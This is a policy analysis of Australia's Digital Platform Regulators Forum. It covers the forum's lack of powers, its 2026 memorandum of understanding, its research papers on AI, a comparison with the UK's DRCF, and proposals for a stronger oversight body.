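# The limits of Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) and the debate over a stronger regulator

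## How DP-REG works and what it has no power to do

The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) is a group of four Australian regulators that share information and coordinate their work on digital platforms, such as search engines, social media, private messaging services and online marketplaces. Its members are the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law; the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications; the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), who deals with online abuse and harmful content; and the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). They formed DP-REG by agreement in March 2022. It is non-statutory, meaning no act of parliament established it, so it has no legal powers of its own. Its priorities for 2024 to 2026, restated in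 its current work program (DP-REG 2026), include the risks and benefits of AI models. DP-REG is therefore part of a larger debate over whether Australia can leave AI to existing regulators that coordinate, or needs something stronger.

The four regulators had worked together informally before 2022. The ACCC began examining digital platforms in 2017 and published the final report of its Digital Platforms Inquiry in 2019. Reforms followed in several areas of law at once, and each regulator was dealing with different aspects of the same large multinational companies. eSafety announced the forum in *Digital regulators unite to help reign in market power of Big Tech*, an ambitious title given that the forum cannot fine anyone. In that statement, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said the members faced "similar challenges but in different domains". Rod Sims, then chair of the ACCC, gave a more modest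 reason in iTnews' *Australian watchdogs create Digital Platform Regulators Forum*, saying the forum would help to streamline regulation while the ACCC considered the case for further reform.

The members' own powers are substantial, and they differ a good deal:

- The ACCC enforces competition, consumer protection and fair-trading law. The members also expect it to be the general regulator under the Scams Prevention Framework, a new regime for banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms.
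- The ACMA regulates broadcasting, radiocommunications, telecommunications, spam, telemarketing and interactive gambling.
- eSafety administers the Online Safety Act 2021. According to the explanatory memorandum that the Australian Government attached to the bill for that act, it handles complaints about the cyberbullying of children, the cyber-abuse of adults and the sharing of intimate images without consent, and it runs a scheme for online content. The office sits within the ACMA, though the Commissioner is independent.
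- The OAIC regulates privacy and freedom of information.

### The terms of reference

DP-REG operates under short terms of reference, which it publishes on its website. One member at a time serves as chair, who sets the forward agenda, presides over meetings and seeks the other members' agreement to any activity. A secretariat organises the meetings, circulates papers and takes minutes. When DP-REG launched, the chair was to rotate every six months, iTnews reported. The current terms set no interval, and the members review the arrangement once a year.

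The heads of the four regulators meet twice a year to set the broad direction and annual priorities. A steering committee of senior staff meets every two months to exchange news, share information on issues that span their remits and discuss the forum's activities. The members can also create working groups below the committee. DP-REG's *Inquiry into the influence of international digital platforms*, a letter to a Senate committee from the four heads, describes three: one on technologies such as algorithms, one on codes and regulation, and one on data and research. If the members agree, the chair can also invite outsiders to observe or present, including government departments, foreign regulators and the platforms themselves.

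The heads of the member regulators used their letter to the Senate to explain what DP-REG is. Each regulator addressed the substance of the inquiry in its own submission, covering its own remit.

The terms set three goals for members. The first is to build capacity by developing staff skills and avoiding duplicated effort. The second is to promote regulatory coherence, so that companies do not face conflicting expectations from different agencies, and to look for conflicts between legal regimes. The third is to respond to emerging risks and opportunities by studying new technology early and, where appropriate, considering a strategic response.

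A fifth regulator can join DP-REG only if all existing members agree, and any change to the forum's terms needs each member's written consent. A single member can therefore block either change.

The same document sets out the forum's limits. DP-REG "is not a decision-making body" and does not affect its members' existing powers, functions or responsibilities. The terms create no enforceable rights or legally binding obligations, and members remain free to deal with each other outside the forum. Each member pays its own costs. Cyber security and cybercrime are out of scope, so an AI system that helped someone break into a network would fall outside the forum's remit. The boundary is blurry, though, because the members count scams among their shared problems, and many scams are online crimes.

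### The 2026 memorandum of understanding

For its first four years, the forum had little more in writing than this. Between 28 May and 2 June 2026, the four heads signed DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), an agreement on how they would cooperate. It took effect with the last signature, and AdNews reported it on 17 June in *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026).

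Most of what the memorandum (MoU) adds is about sharing information. A member may choose to share information if no legal constraint prevents it, the recipient has agreed to receive it, and the member reasonably believes that sharing would help another member's work on digital platforms or otherwise serve DP-REG's objectives. A member requesting information explains why it wants the material, how it will use it and who else might see it. The supplier can attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the material on. The recipient is to warn the supplier as soon as it reasonably can if the material leaks or if a court, a Senate committee or a freedom of information applicant seeks it.

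Clause 5.8 lets a member decline all or part of a request "for any reason", unless another law requires it to share.

Under the text, DP-REG members may consult each other, second staff, train together and write joint publications. They will also explore "opportunities for coordination and joint action", but nothing commits them to take joint action.

Clause 4.2 of the agreement rules out binding legal, financial or other resource obligations, and a member can leave on 14 days' written notice. When it announced the agreement, DP-REG stressed that each regulator would continue to carry out its statutory functions independently.

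The MoU still has some value, because law is only one of the reasons agencies keep information to themselves. *Good > Better > Best. Changes in Public Integrity*, a 2009 speech by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, described a cultural reason. Agencies that spend their time preparing court cases look first to protect what they have gathered, and they worry about losing control of it once another agency holds it and a freedom of information request can reach it there. The MoU's handling rules address that worry quite directly, as does the appendix, which designates a contact officer in each agency by position. A regulator that was legally free to share but nervous about it now has less reason to refuse.

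The MoU does not help a regulator that cannot legally share information. DP-REG's announcement acknowledges this limit with the phrase "where permitted by law".

How much DP-REG's members can share depends on the information. They can easily share published research. DP-REG's *Joint statement ACCC digital platform services inquiry 2020 2025* records that the ACCC drew on an ACMA consumer survey and an eSafety report about teenagers when it examined app marketplaces. Material from an investigation is harder to share. Under section 155 of its act, the ACCC can compel a company to hand over documents, and a person cannot refuse on the ground that a document might incriminate them, according to the text of the section on Australian Competition Law, a reference site. Because the ACCC has this power, it has to be careful with what it collects, and section 155AAA prohibits its commissioners, staff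 and consultants from disclosing protected information, subject to exceptions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman described the section as a broad power to share confidential information in certain circumstances, and the ACCC tells members of the public that it may pass their personal information to another regulator. But an official has to find an exception that fits the particular document before sending it to the OAIC or eSafety, however useful it would be to them.

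eSafety has its own rule. Section 212 of the Online Safety Act lists the bodies to which the Commissioner may disclose information. In September 2026 the government published an exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which would replace much of that list with a single entry: any Commonwealth entity. That class takes in the other three DP-REG members. It is a sensible repair, and the members could not have made it themselves by signing an agreement with one another.

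### A companion chatbot

Suppose a company offers teenagers a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The company stores intimate conversations with 13-year-olds and uses them for advertising. It falsely tells parents that psychologists have checked the app. The chatbot also occasionally encourages a distressed user to self-harm.

The children's data is a matter for the OAIC, which can act under privacy law. The Information Commissioner is also developing a more specific tool, a Children's Online Privacy Code, which must be registered by December 2026, according to the Australian Government's response to a Senate committee.

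The false claim about psychologists is a consumer protection matter for the ACCC, which could use section 155 to obtain the company's internal documents.

The self-harm content falls to eSafety, whose powers are changing. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. According to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026), the Act requires online providers to detect and reduce risks from harmful content and to assess their risks in writing every year. It covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The duty does not apply yet. Both the September draft and The Straits Times' *Australia seeks global alliance to fight Big Tech on child harms* (2026) put its start 12 months after the bill becomes law. Until then, eSafety would have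 to use the older content scheme and its industry codes and standards, which the new regime will replace, according to Mallesons' law firm note *Digital duty of care* (2026).

The ACMA would probably have nothing to do, unless the company also sent its users spam.

So three regulators could each open a case against one company over one product. DP-REG could help them coordinate, though each would still have to prove its own case under its own act. Staff might learn at a steering committee meeting that all three had complaints about the same app. They could agree on who would approach the company first, to avoid sending it three overlapping sets of questions, and they could issue a joint warning to parents. They could also share evidence. Under the September draft, a provider must give eSafety its written risk assessment within 30 days of a request. If that assessment showed that the company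 knew about the self-harm problem while it was advertising the app as safe, the ACCC would want to read it, but its access would depend on section 212 and on eSafety's willingness to share.

Now suppose eSafety wants the company to verify every user's age and scan conversations for signs of self-harm, but the OAIC thinks this would make the company collect even more sensitive data about children, which was the original complaint. Such a clash is realistic, because the two agencies signed a separate agreement on 23 April 2026 to cooperate where their functions overlap, including on age assurance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner and Office of the Australian Information Commissioner signed a memorandum* (2026).

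Under DP-REG's MoU, contact officers at eSafety and the OAIC would first try to settle the disagreement, then their managers would join in, and as a last resort it would go to the two agencies' representatives on the steering committee. The procedure provides for no vote, arbitrator or referral to a minister if the representatives cannot agree. eSafety would then apply its own reading of the Online Safety Act, and the OAIC its own reading of the Privacy Act. The September draft reduces the conflict a little by making the effect on privacy one of the factors in deciding which safety measures are reasonably practicable. But eSafety would weigh that factor when deciding whether to enforce, and DP-REG gives the OAIC no way to overrule it. The company might face incompatible expectations from the two agencies until a court chose between them.

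Or suppose that no regulator acts, because the OAIC is short of investigators, the ACCC has ranked other cases higher, and eSafety prefers to wait for the new duty to begin. Each decision is defensible on its own. The chair could do little more than put the chatbot on the agenda and ask the others what they intend to do. DP-REG cannot investigate, name a lead agency or set a deadline, and its terms give it no role in handling complaints from the public. Families may eventually be able to sue for damages without the forum's involvement. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the new law gives Australians new powers to pursue damages, and Taylor's *Digital duty of care laws* (2026) describes wider avenues for compensation as one of the law's aims.

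This would be a coordination gap, a failure that arises because regulators with sufficient powers do not act together. A legal gap is a harm that no existing law lets any regulator address, so coordination through DP-REG cannot close it. For example, a better-behaved version of the same chatbot might have honest advertising, careful data handling and no talk of self-harm, yet still leave children so attached to it that they withdraw from their friends. It is much less clear which of the older laws that would breach. The lower house has since amended the duty of care bill so that its definition of harmful material and conduct would cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

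### Powers, money and authority

Critics of DP-REG often call it toothless, and the word runs together three separate things that the forum lacks.

DP-REG has no legal powers, so it cannot demand a document, issue an order or seek a penalty. In the chatbot case this hardly matters, because its members can do all of these things and the penalties are large. In October The Straits Times put the maximum fine under the duty of care bill at A$109.2 million. By the time the bill passed, ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) was reporting that companies could face multibillion-dollar fines. Giving DP-REG the same powers would mostly duplicate those its members already have. Where the problem is a gap in the law, new powers are needed, but Parliament could give them to a member just as well as to the forum.

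DP-REG also has no money or staff of its own. Each member bears its own costs, so the ACCC or the OAIC pays for the time its officials spend on DP-REG projects, and an agency under pressure has a reason to send fewer people. An appropriation would fix this. The forum could then do more research and keep specialists whom no single member could justify hiring, though it still could not gain access to the ACCC's files.

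In the hard cases, the forum most plainly lacks the authority to settle disagreements. Even with the other two things it lacks, a large budget and the power to compel documents, it would be no closer to deciding whether eSafety or the OAIC was right about scanning children's conversations. Someone would need the authority to choose, or at least to require the two agencies to reach a joint position by a certain date. The closest thing in existing law may be the eSafety Commissioner's function of coordinating the relevant activities of Commonwealth departments, authorities and agencies, which the Australian Government listed in its memorandum to the 2021 bill. But coordinating other agencies falls well short of directing them, and eSafety could hardly referee a dispute to which it was a party. Making the forum permanent would not give it this authority either. Such authority would cost very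 little money to create, but it is probably the hardest of the three to grant, because Parliament made these regulators independent on purpose and any referee would take some of that independence away.

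## What DP-REG has produced, compared with the UK forum

A forum without powers, money or the authority to settle disputes can still do research, and most of DP-REG's visible effort has gone into that. The members have published four working papers, all of them in DP-REG's *Publications*, a dated list on its website:

- The first (June 2023) summarised existing research on the harms and risks of common algorithms, such as those that platforms use to moderate and recommend content. According to APO's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum*, a page in an online policy library, it was the first output of the members' joint work on technology.
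- The second (October 2023) covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It set out their benefits, risks and harms, and how they intersect with each regulator's remit.
- The third (August 2024) did the same for multimodal foundation models, a type of generative AI that handles text, images and audio.
- The fourth (September 2025) dealt with immersive technologies, such as virtual reality headsets and smart glasses.

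The members wrote DP-REG's fourth paper, *Examination of technology* (2025), to build a shared understanding of the technology and inform wider policy work. The paper first explains the hardware and software, then covers privacy, consumer protection, competition, media and online safety in turn. Much of it is a collection of the four agencies' separate concerns. The OAIC worries about the extra personal data that headsets collect, the ACCC about scams, manipulation and barriers to new competitors, the ACMA about gambling and disinformation, and eSafety about abuse that feels more real.

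The paper is more useful where these concerns overlap. A headset may record eye movements, facial expressions and heartbeat. That raises privacy concerns for the OAIC, but a company could also use the data to manipulate the wearer into buying something, which is a matter for the ACCC. A regulator working alone could easily miss one of these problems.

The members concluded that existing legal rules can address the potential harms "where those frameworks apply". That is close to true by definition, so a reader can't learn from it where the legal gaps are. The members did point to competition and online safety reforms, then under consideration, that might strengthen the response.

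Immersive technology was a slightly odd subject for 2025. In DP-REG's review of 2024–25, its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin of the ACMA, described an "exponential rise" in generative AI products over the year. The immersive technology paper, DP-REG's fourth, quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer reportedly wondered whether the company's virtual worlds would prove "a legendary misadventure". But DP-REG had already covered generative AI twice, and the fourth paper also covers the use of the two technologies together, for example to create a lifelike intimate experience of a person without their consent.

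### Whether anything followed

The working papers have two documented uses. DP-REG reported in June 2025 that the ACCC drew on the papers on AI and algorithms during its five-year inquiry into digital platform services, when it examined how generative AI might affect competition in related markets. DP-REG also used the multimodal paper to prepare its October 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails, which were binding duties for high-risk AI that the government proposed and later dropped.

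Both uses are real but modest. The ACCC helped write the papers, so its use of them shows that joint research was useful to a member, which is easier to achieve than persuading an outsider. The second use was by DP-REG itself. Neither is a change in a law or in a company's conduct. The papers may also have helped staff handle cases better, which is their main purpose, but nobody seems to have measured that.

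Besides the guardrails submission, DP-REG made four others between February 2023 and July 2024. Two were about AI, one to the industry department's consultation on safe and responsible AI and the other to a Senate committee on AI adoption. The other two were about the influence of international platforms and the effects of social media.

DP-REG has issued fewer joint statements. Its June 2025 statement marked the end of the ACCC's inquiry and supported the ACCC's recommendation that the government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum. On 7 May 2026, the members issued another in support of minimum standards for how platforms handle complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum issued joint statement on internal dispute resolution standards* (2026).

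Staff training gets less public attention, though it may matter more. Members hold internal sessions on research, data, codes and policy development. In 2025 their staff also joined panel discussions with companies, academics and civil society groups on subjects including generative AI and digital literacy. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney coordinated the panels. An investigator who has met counterparts at the other three agencies knows whom to call about an unfamiliar app. This benefit is plausible and inexpensive, but hard for outsiders to observe.

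### The 2026 program

AI has a surprisingly small place in DP-REG's current plans. The 2026 work program mentions AI models once, in the last of five strategic priorities carried over from 2024. None of the activities DP-REG lists for the year refers to AI. The members plan to meet civil society groups, scope new panel discussions, share skills, explore joint action and keep in touch with foreign forums. The MoU was also on the list.

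The most specific item in DP-REG's plans is about complaints. In 2019 the ACCC found that consumers and small businesses had no effective way to resolve disputes with digital platforms. It recommended minimum standards for the platforms' own complaints processes and an independent ombuds scheme for disputes those processes fail to settle. Seven years later, DP-REG plans to gather intelligence on which disputes still fall outside the Scams Prevention Framework and other schemes, and then look for policy options with government, industry and civil society.

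This is a sensible subject for a forum, because someone locked out of a business account may not know which regulator to approach, and perhaps none of them can help. But the members can only describe the gap and recommend a remedy. Someone else would have to create an ombuds scheme with binding decisions.

For 2026 to 2028, DP-REG has kept its three goals but changed the priorities beneath them. It has replaced the priority that named AI, on understanding and responding to technology, with "right-size regulation", which means supporting innovation that raises productivity while protecting Australians. The members may expect to handle AI within their own remits, as eSafety will when it applies the new duty of care to chatbots. Even so, the plans contain less joint regulatory work on AI than DP-REG produced in 2023 and 2024.

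DP-REG has also set itself four measures of progress:

- sign the MoU by 30 June 2026
- hold an event with civil society groups during the year and survey the attendees' satisfaction
- run a series of training sessions for members
- release a paper on dispute resolution.

It met the first with four weeks to spare. The May statement on complaints might count towards the last, but much of it is a promise to gather intelligence.

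All four measures count activities. DP-REG says that coordination cuts compliance costs and addresses emerging harms, but it could meet every target without either happening. The members could publish better measures, such as how many requests for information they made under the MoU, how many they refused, how long the answers took, and how often two regulators sent a company one set of questions instead of two. DP-REG writes yearly reviews of its own work, but its publications list contains no independent evaluation.

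### Cramer's study of five forums

The closest thing to an outside assessment is *Collaborative Oversight*, a 2025 essay by Dana Louise Cramer, a doctoral candidate in Toronto. It compares the forums of the UK, the Netherlands, Ireland, Australia and Canada, using theories of governance and regulation and the forums' public documents.

Cramer found that no forum had yet produced joint regulation. The method suits that finding fairly well, because regulators normally publicise orders and fines. It is much weaker at detecting informal help. If the OAIC phoned eSafety to warn it about a company, Cramer would have had no way of knowing, and such calls are a large part of a forum's purpose.

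Cramer rated the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) the most transparent of the five groups and Ireland's, which had no website, the least. DP-REG also did well on transparency, as it had its own site with publications and contact details. Cramer criticised the expertise of all five groups and wanted regulators to hire more specialists, bring others in on contract and set up working groups with people from outside government.

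Cramer also criticised forums that lacked a memorandum of understanding covering all their members, citing Canada's as the example. The only agreement Cramer found there was about spam and left out the Copyright Board, which had joined the forum later. Canada's forum otherwise relied on terms of reference, which Cramer thought too weak a basis for coordinated regulation.

DP-REG was in much the same position until June 2026. Its new MoU answers the criticism about information sharing, and the secondments it allows could spread expertise among the regulators, though it doesn't fund any new experts. The agreement falls short of Cramer's hope that an MoU would give a forum some "teeth", because it doesn't commit any member to share information or act jointly.

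Cramer's essay argues that forums spend too much time on AI. It borrows from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller in treating AI as a collection of components that existing regulators can handle under their current mandates. Cramer therefore thinks a forum should study companies and how they make money, and treat new technology as something that grows out of those businesses.

DP-REG has done roughly the opposite, with four papers organised by technology. Cramer's view has considerable merit. The October 2023 paper on language models describes systems that are now several generations old, while companies funded by advertising still have much the same reasons to collect data and hold people's attention. A regulator deciding whether a companion chatbot exploits teenagers would probably learn more from the company's revenue targets than from an explanation of how the model predicts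 words.

But one AI model can underlie thousands of products from companies with quite different businesses. If four regulators all need to know how such a model fails, it makes sense for them to investigate it once, together. DP-REG also cannot demand the internal documents that contain revenue targets. A forum that works from published research will tend to write about technology, because that is what the research covers. The ACCC, a regulator, came closer to what Cramer has in mind with its platform inquiry, which took five years and produced ten reports on particular digital services.

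### The UK forum's larger budget

The DRCF was the model for the other forums, and it has no more legal power than DP-REG. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) make it a voluntary, unincorporated body whose decisions cannot direct or compel a member. It does have a chief executive, a core team and a shared budget.

| | DP-REG | DRCF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Non-statutory | Non-statutory |
| Members | ACCC, ACMA, eSafety, OAIC | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Ofcom, Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |
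| Leadership | A chair from one member | A chair from one member for a year, and a chief executive for an initial two years |
| Staff | A secretariat for meetings | A core team of people from the members |
| Funding | Each member pays its own costs | An annual budget, normally in equal shares |
| Heads meet | Twice a year | Quarterly |
| Notice to leave | 14 days | Three months or the rest of the workplan period, whichever is longer |
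| Advice service for firms | None in its program | AI and Digital Hub, then a Thematic Innovation Hub |

DP-REG and the UK forum have similar memberships. Ofcom regulates both communications and online safety, so it covers most of the combined work of the ACMA and eSafety. The main difference is that the UK forum includes a financial regulator, the FCA, and DP-REG does not.

Because the two forums' legal positions are so similar, comparing them mostly tests what resources add. The test is rough because Britain has a larger population and its government has pushed regulators hard to support growth.

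The money has paid for a fuller program. Before setting its *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), the DRCF asked the public what it should work on and received 47 responses, about half from industry and most of the rest from civil society and academia. The workplan commits the forum to projects on AI assurance, deepfakes and agentic AI (systems that carry out complex tasks on their own). Members also agreed to compare how their regimes apply to AI and to "identify and resolve any points of conflict". The workplan also covers cybersecurity, which DP-REG excludes.

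The DRCF published its planned paper on the future of agentic AI, and another on what firms and others had told it about adopting AI, according to its *Annual Reports*. In its sixth workplan, the DRCF (2026) added research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate its members' studies. The DRCF was starting new AI projects in the same year that AI dropped out of DP-REG's named priorities.

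### The AI and Digital Hub

The DRCF has also offered individual firms joint advice, which DP-REG has never done. Its AI and Digital Hub, a year-long pilot that began in April 2024, provided free, informal advice and was open to innovators whose products were regulated by at least two DRCF members. An Australian start-up building a companion chatbot would have to ask several agencies the same question and reconcile their answers itself.

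The DRCF published the results in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), and DP-REG could usefully be as frank. Thirty firms and other organisations applied. Nine received full responses and 11 received partial help. The target was to answer within eight weeks, but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days (roughly 13 to 24 weeks). The project cost £1,269,248, including £256,009 to set it up.

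That comes to about £63,000 for each applicant helped. This is a lot for non-binding advice, even though the money also paid for a marketing campaign, an evaluation and eight anonymised case studies that other firms can read, and a second year would not have needed the same set-up costs.

The DRCF commissioned an independent evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a consultancy, which used interviews, documents and feedback. Firms reported that they understood the rules better, saved time and money, and felt more confident. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing what requirements existed, and another made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. These accounts are encouraging, but firms that have just had free help from a regulator are likely to describe it favourably. The evaluators recommended continuing the service, expanding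 it modestly and adding others, such as short, intensive "regulatory sprints".

The delays arose partly because some firms did not know what to ask and some of the relevant guidance was still changing. Each answer also needed approval from every regulator involved, and the four had different sign-off procedures and appetites for risk. Although they had a lead regulator for each case, policy and legal specialists on the project and a board of directors that met fortnightly, the DRCF acknowledged that fully cohesive responses were still an ambition.

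The UK forum's budget brought the regulators together and paid for people to draft the answers, but each regulator kept its veto. DP-REG would run into the same problem if it opened a hub, probably sooner, because it has no central team to seek each regulator's approval. The British regulators only had to agree on advice, and a joint enforcement decision would be harder to agree on.

The DRCF has since changed the format. In October 2025 it launched the Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one priority topic at a time, starting with agentic AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF launches new Thematic Innovation Hub and publishes call for views* (2025). In September 2025 it received £800,000 to build a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation, as reported in the DRCF's *News & Events*. Both should reach more firms than case-by-case advice, and four regulators may find general guidance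 easier to approve.

### What the House of Lords wanted in law

In 2019 the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation between regulators would not be enough, and proposed a Digital Authority that could instruct them to deal with particular problems. The regulators set up the DRCF the following year, and the committee's *Digital regulation* (2021) called the new forum "a small step in the right direction".

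It complained mainly that nobody had overall responsibility. The DRCF had no rigorous process for resolving conflicts between regulators, and it did not answer directly to Parliament. Witnesses warned that a voluntary forum could dissolve with little notice. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, objected to "a small, self-selecting group" discussing children's rights without a seat for the Children's Commissioner. Kate Davies, an Ofcom director, replied that expanding the forum too quickly would make it harder to get anything done.

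The committee wanted Parliament to turn the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair, other independent members and the power to resolve conflicts between regulators. It also wanted regulators to have legal duties to consult and cooperate, and legal routes for sharing information, so that they could pool their powers and regulate jointly where appropriate. It asked for a joint parliamentary committee to oversee digital regulation. It did not want to merge the regulators because it feared that a single regulator would be too unwieldy to manage.

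The DRCF told the committee that an overarching authority would create more interfaces to coordinate and might duplicate scarce resources. But according to a House of Lords Library briefing, its three founding members had already acknowledged "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" in April 2021 and suggested duties to consult and cooperate.

The government sided with the regulators and rejected the board in March 2022, arguing that a body with power to direct regulators would blur their independence and accountability. It said ministers and Parliament should settle trade-offs between the regulators' remits. In a debate that July, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022), the minister Lord Parkinson also praised the forum's agility and cited the creation of similar bodies in the Netherlands and Australia as a sign of its appeal.

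The argument about accountability is a good one, because how much privacy to give up for children's safety is a political question, and voters cannot remove the chair of a regulatory board. But Parliament rarely revisits a statute when two regulators disagree about it, so in practice the trade-off stays with the regulators, who may not agree. The argument about agility now looks weaker. The DRCF was quick to set up, but the Hub's record suggests that a body that needs everyone's consent can be slow to produce an answer.

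The government conceded more on duties and information sharing. Parkinson promised to update the law so that Ofcom could disclose information to the other DRCF members for its online safety work. The CMA's Digital Markets Unit would have to consult other regulators, and so would the ICO when it considered growth, innovation and competition. These provisions applied to particular regimes and did not create a general duty to cooperate.

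The DRCF still has no statutory basis. Its 2025/26 workplan called it a non-statutory forum, and the FCA still describes it as having been launched as a voluntary one. But some of the cooperation between its members now rests on legislation. The DRCF says their joint work on digital markets is underpinned by the act that gave the CMA its new powers in January 2025. Australia's draft change to eSafety's disclosure rule would also use legislation to support cooperation between regulators.

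## Proposals for a stronger body to oversee digital platforms

Australian politicians, companies and civil society groups have also asked for something stronger than a voluntary forum. The issue came up at a Senate hearing in Canberra on 22 August 2023, during the Senate Economics References Committee's inquiry into the influence of large foreign platforms. The committee asked DP-REG's members which agency was responsible for protecting Australians from paying for subscriptions they no longer used. The regulators could not name one, according to *Chapter 10*, the closing chapter of the committee's report.

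David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, said this was a problem across the whole field. He said there was no lead agency and "no-one who's ultimately responsible", which must frustrate the regulators and was surely one reason they had formed an informal forum. Elizabeth Hampton, a deputy commissioner at the OAIC, disagreed, saying the four regulators had come together because each brought "an important different lens", and that coordinating these perspectives produced a good outcome for Australians. Committee members still worried that nobody was ultimately responsible when a gap appeared. Creina Chapman, deputy chair of the ACMA, replied that any gap was "a legal gap", not a missing regulator.

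Chapman was probably right about subscriptions. The ACCC can already act against misleading conduct, such as an app lying about its price or how to cancel. But an app that states its price honestly may break no law by charging someone $15 a month for two years after they last opened it.

One way to tell a legal gap from a coordination gap is to ask whether a single diligent regulator with all four agencies' current powers could stop the harm. If it could, the agencies are failing to act together or are short of money. If it couldn't, rearranging the agencies won't help, and Parliament has to change the law.

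The ACCC's September 2022 interim report had already recommended an economy-wide ban on unfair trading practices, which might have covered the subscriptions. The Treasury published a consultation paper on such practices nine days after the hearing, and Parliament of Australia's *Government Senators' additional comments* listed it among the reforms under way. In June 2025 the ACCC was still asking for the ban. It had found practices on digital platforms that may be unfair without breaching consumer law, according to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Key ACCC report sets the stage for tougher digital platform regulation*. A lead agency would probably have given the government much the same advice.

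Shoebridge's complaint better fits a case like the companion chatbot that three regulators could pursue but none does. Hampton's lenses are little help there, because a regulator still has to take the case.

### A permanent DP-REG

The ACCC proposed the smallest change. In its *March 2025 final report* (2025), released that June, it recommended that the government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum. The law firm JWS (2025) gives the fuller wording, which adds "adequate resources" for sharing information and collaborating. DP-REG's membership and legal powers would not change.

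The other members backed the idea. In a joint statement, DP-REG's members said permanence would help them monitor issues that cut across their remits, carry out joint research and keep regulation cohesive. The forum already does all of this, and the members wrote that they "would continue this initiative" in these ways.

Endorsement alone would therefore change little. It would make it more awkward for a new agency head to leave the forum, and it might encourage departments to consult the forum when they draft laws. But a later government could drop the endorsement without having to repeal an act of parliament.

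The resources matter more. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, a consumer think tank, told the Senate committee that regulators needed data scientists, AI engineers and security analysts to catch problems before they caused widespread harm. If DP-REG had the funding to employ a few of these specialists, some coordination gaps would be less likely because someone would have time to notice them.

The government does not appear to have formally answered the recommendation. The *Government's response to the ACCC Digital Platform Service's Inquiry*, published in December 2023, supported the ACCC's earlier proposals in principle, but it dealt with the 2022 report and predates this recommendation. DP-REG's members then signed their own MoU in 2026, which gave the forum a more formal basis but no funding.

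The ACCC report that proposed a permanent forum also called for new laws to create a digital competition regime and ban unfair trading. When the ACCC released the report, its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said in *Regulatory reform in digital platform markets is needed* that platforms had created harms that "our current competition and consumer laws cannot adequately address".

### More coordination, with ministers and departments involved

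In February 2023 the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University (ANU) proposed a larger structure, in work that Microsoft helped to fund. It has three layers:

- A Tech Policy Ministerial Coordination Meeting, where ministers from different portfolios would discuss proposals before they reach Cabinet.
- A Tech Policy Council of senior officials, which would improve coordination among policymakers and regulators.
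- A Tech Regulators Forum, which would coordinate the regulators, much as DP-REG does now.

None of these bodies would take over a minister's or an agency's existing mandate. auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet domain, supported the model partly for this reason. BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, also wanted the government to consider it. BSA complained that DP-REG included only regulators, not policymakers or industry, and hoped the ANU model would give companies a regular channel for consultation. Microsoft has an obvious interest in a design that adds consultation and no new enforcement powers, though the funding doesn't make the model wrong.

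The model's best feature is that it starts earlier than DP-REG. If the communications minister wanted a law requiring platforms to check users' ages, and the attorney-general was worried about the data those checks would collect, the two could agree on how much data is acceptable before the bill was drafted. Under DP-REG alone, eSafety and the OAIC would have to deal with the disagreement after Parliament had passed the law. The model would also bring legal gaps to the attention of people who can propose laws, a power that a forum of regulators lacks.

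Cabinet is already supposed to reconcile ministers' proposals, though, so the extra meetings would be worthwhile only if they caught conflicts that this process misses. They would also do little for a company that faces contradictory demands under two existing acts.

The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, noted the ANU proposal and suggested a Council of Tech Regulators modelled on the Council of Financial Regulators. Its examples of members were eSafety, the Information Commissioner, the Digital Transformation Agency, the Department of Home Affairs, the Treasury, the Attorney-General's Department and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, but not the ACCC or the ACMA. The council would streamline regulation and reduce red tape, duplicate reporting and parallel consultations. These are real coordination failures that cost companies money, but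 fixing them might not help the users of a harmful product.

The financial council used as the model has no statutory powers either. It brings together the Reserve Bank, the Treasury, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices financial conduct. The governor of the Reserve Bank chairs it. The members share what they see and discuss what to do, and then the agency with the relevant power acts. In October 2021, for example, APRA told banks to use a higher interest rate than before when testing whether home loan applicants could afford their repayments. The council had discussed the risks of rising household debt and supported the move, but APRA made the decision.

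A council without powers can matter, as the financial regulators' council does, but the analogy with DP-REG is weaker in other respects. The financial agencies all want to avoid a banking crisis, and their tools mostly complement each other. Digital regulators more often have conflicting aims, such as more monitoring of children's conversations and less collection of children's data. The financial council also includes the Treasury, which advises on new financial laws, while DP-REG has no government department among its members.

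Australia's financial regulators have not relied on goodwill alone, either. In 2019 the royal commission into misconduct in banking recommended a statutory duty for APRA and ASIC to cooperate and share information, and Parliament enacted one the following year. Two of the financial council's four members now have to cooperate by law, which qualifies any claim that the council is a success for voluntary coordination.

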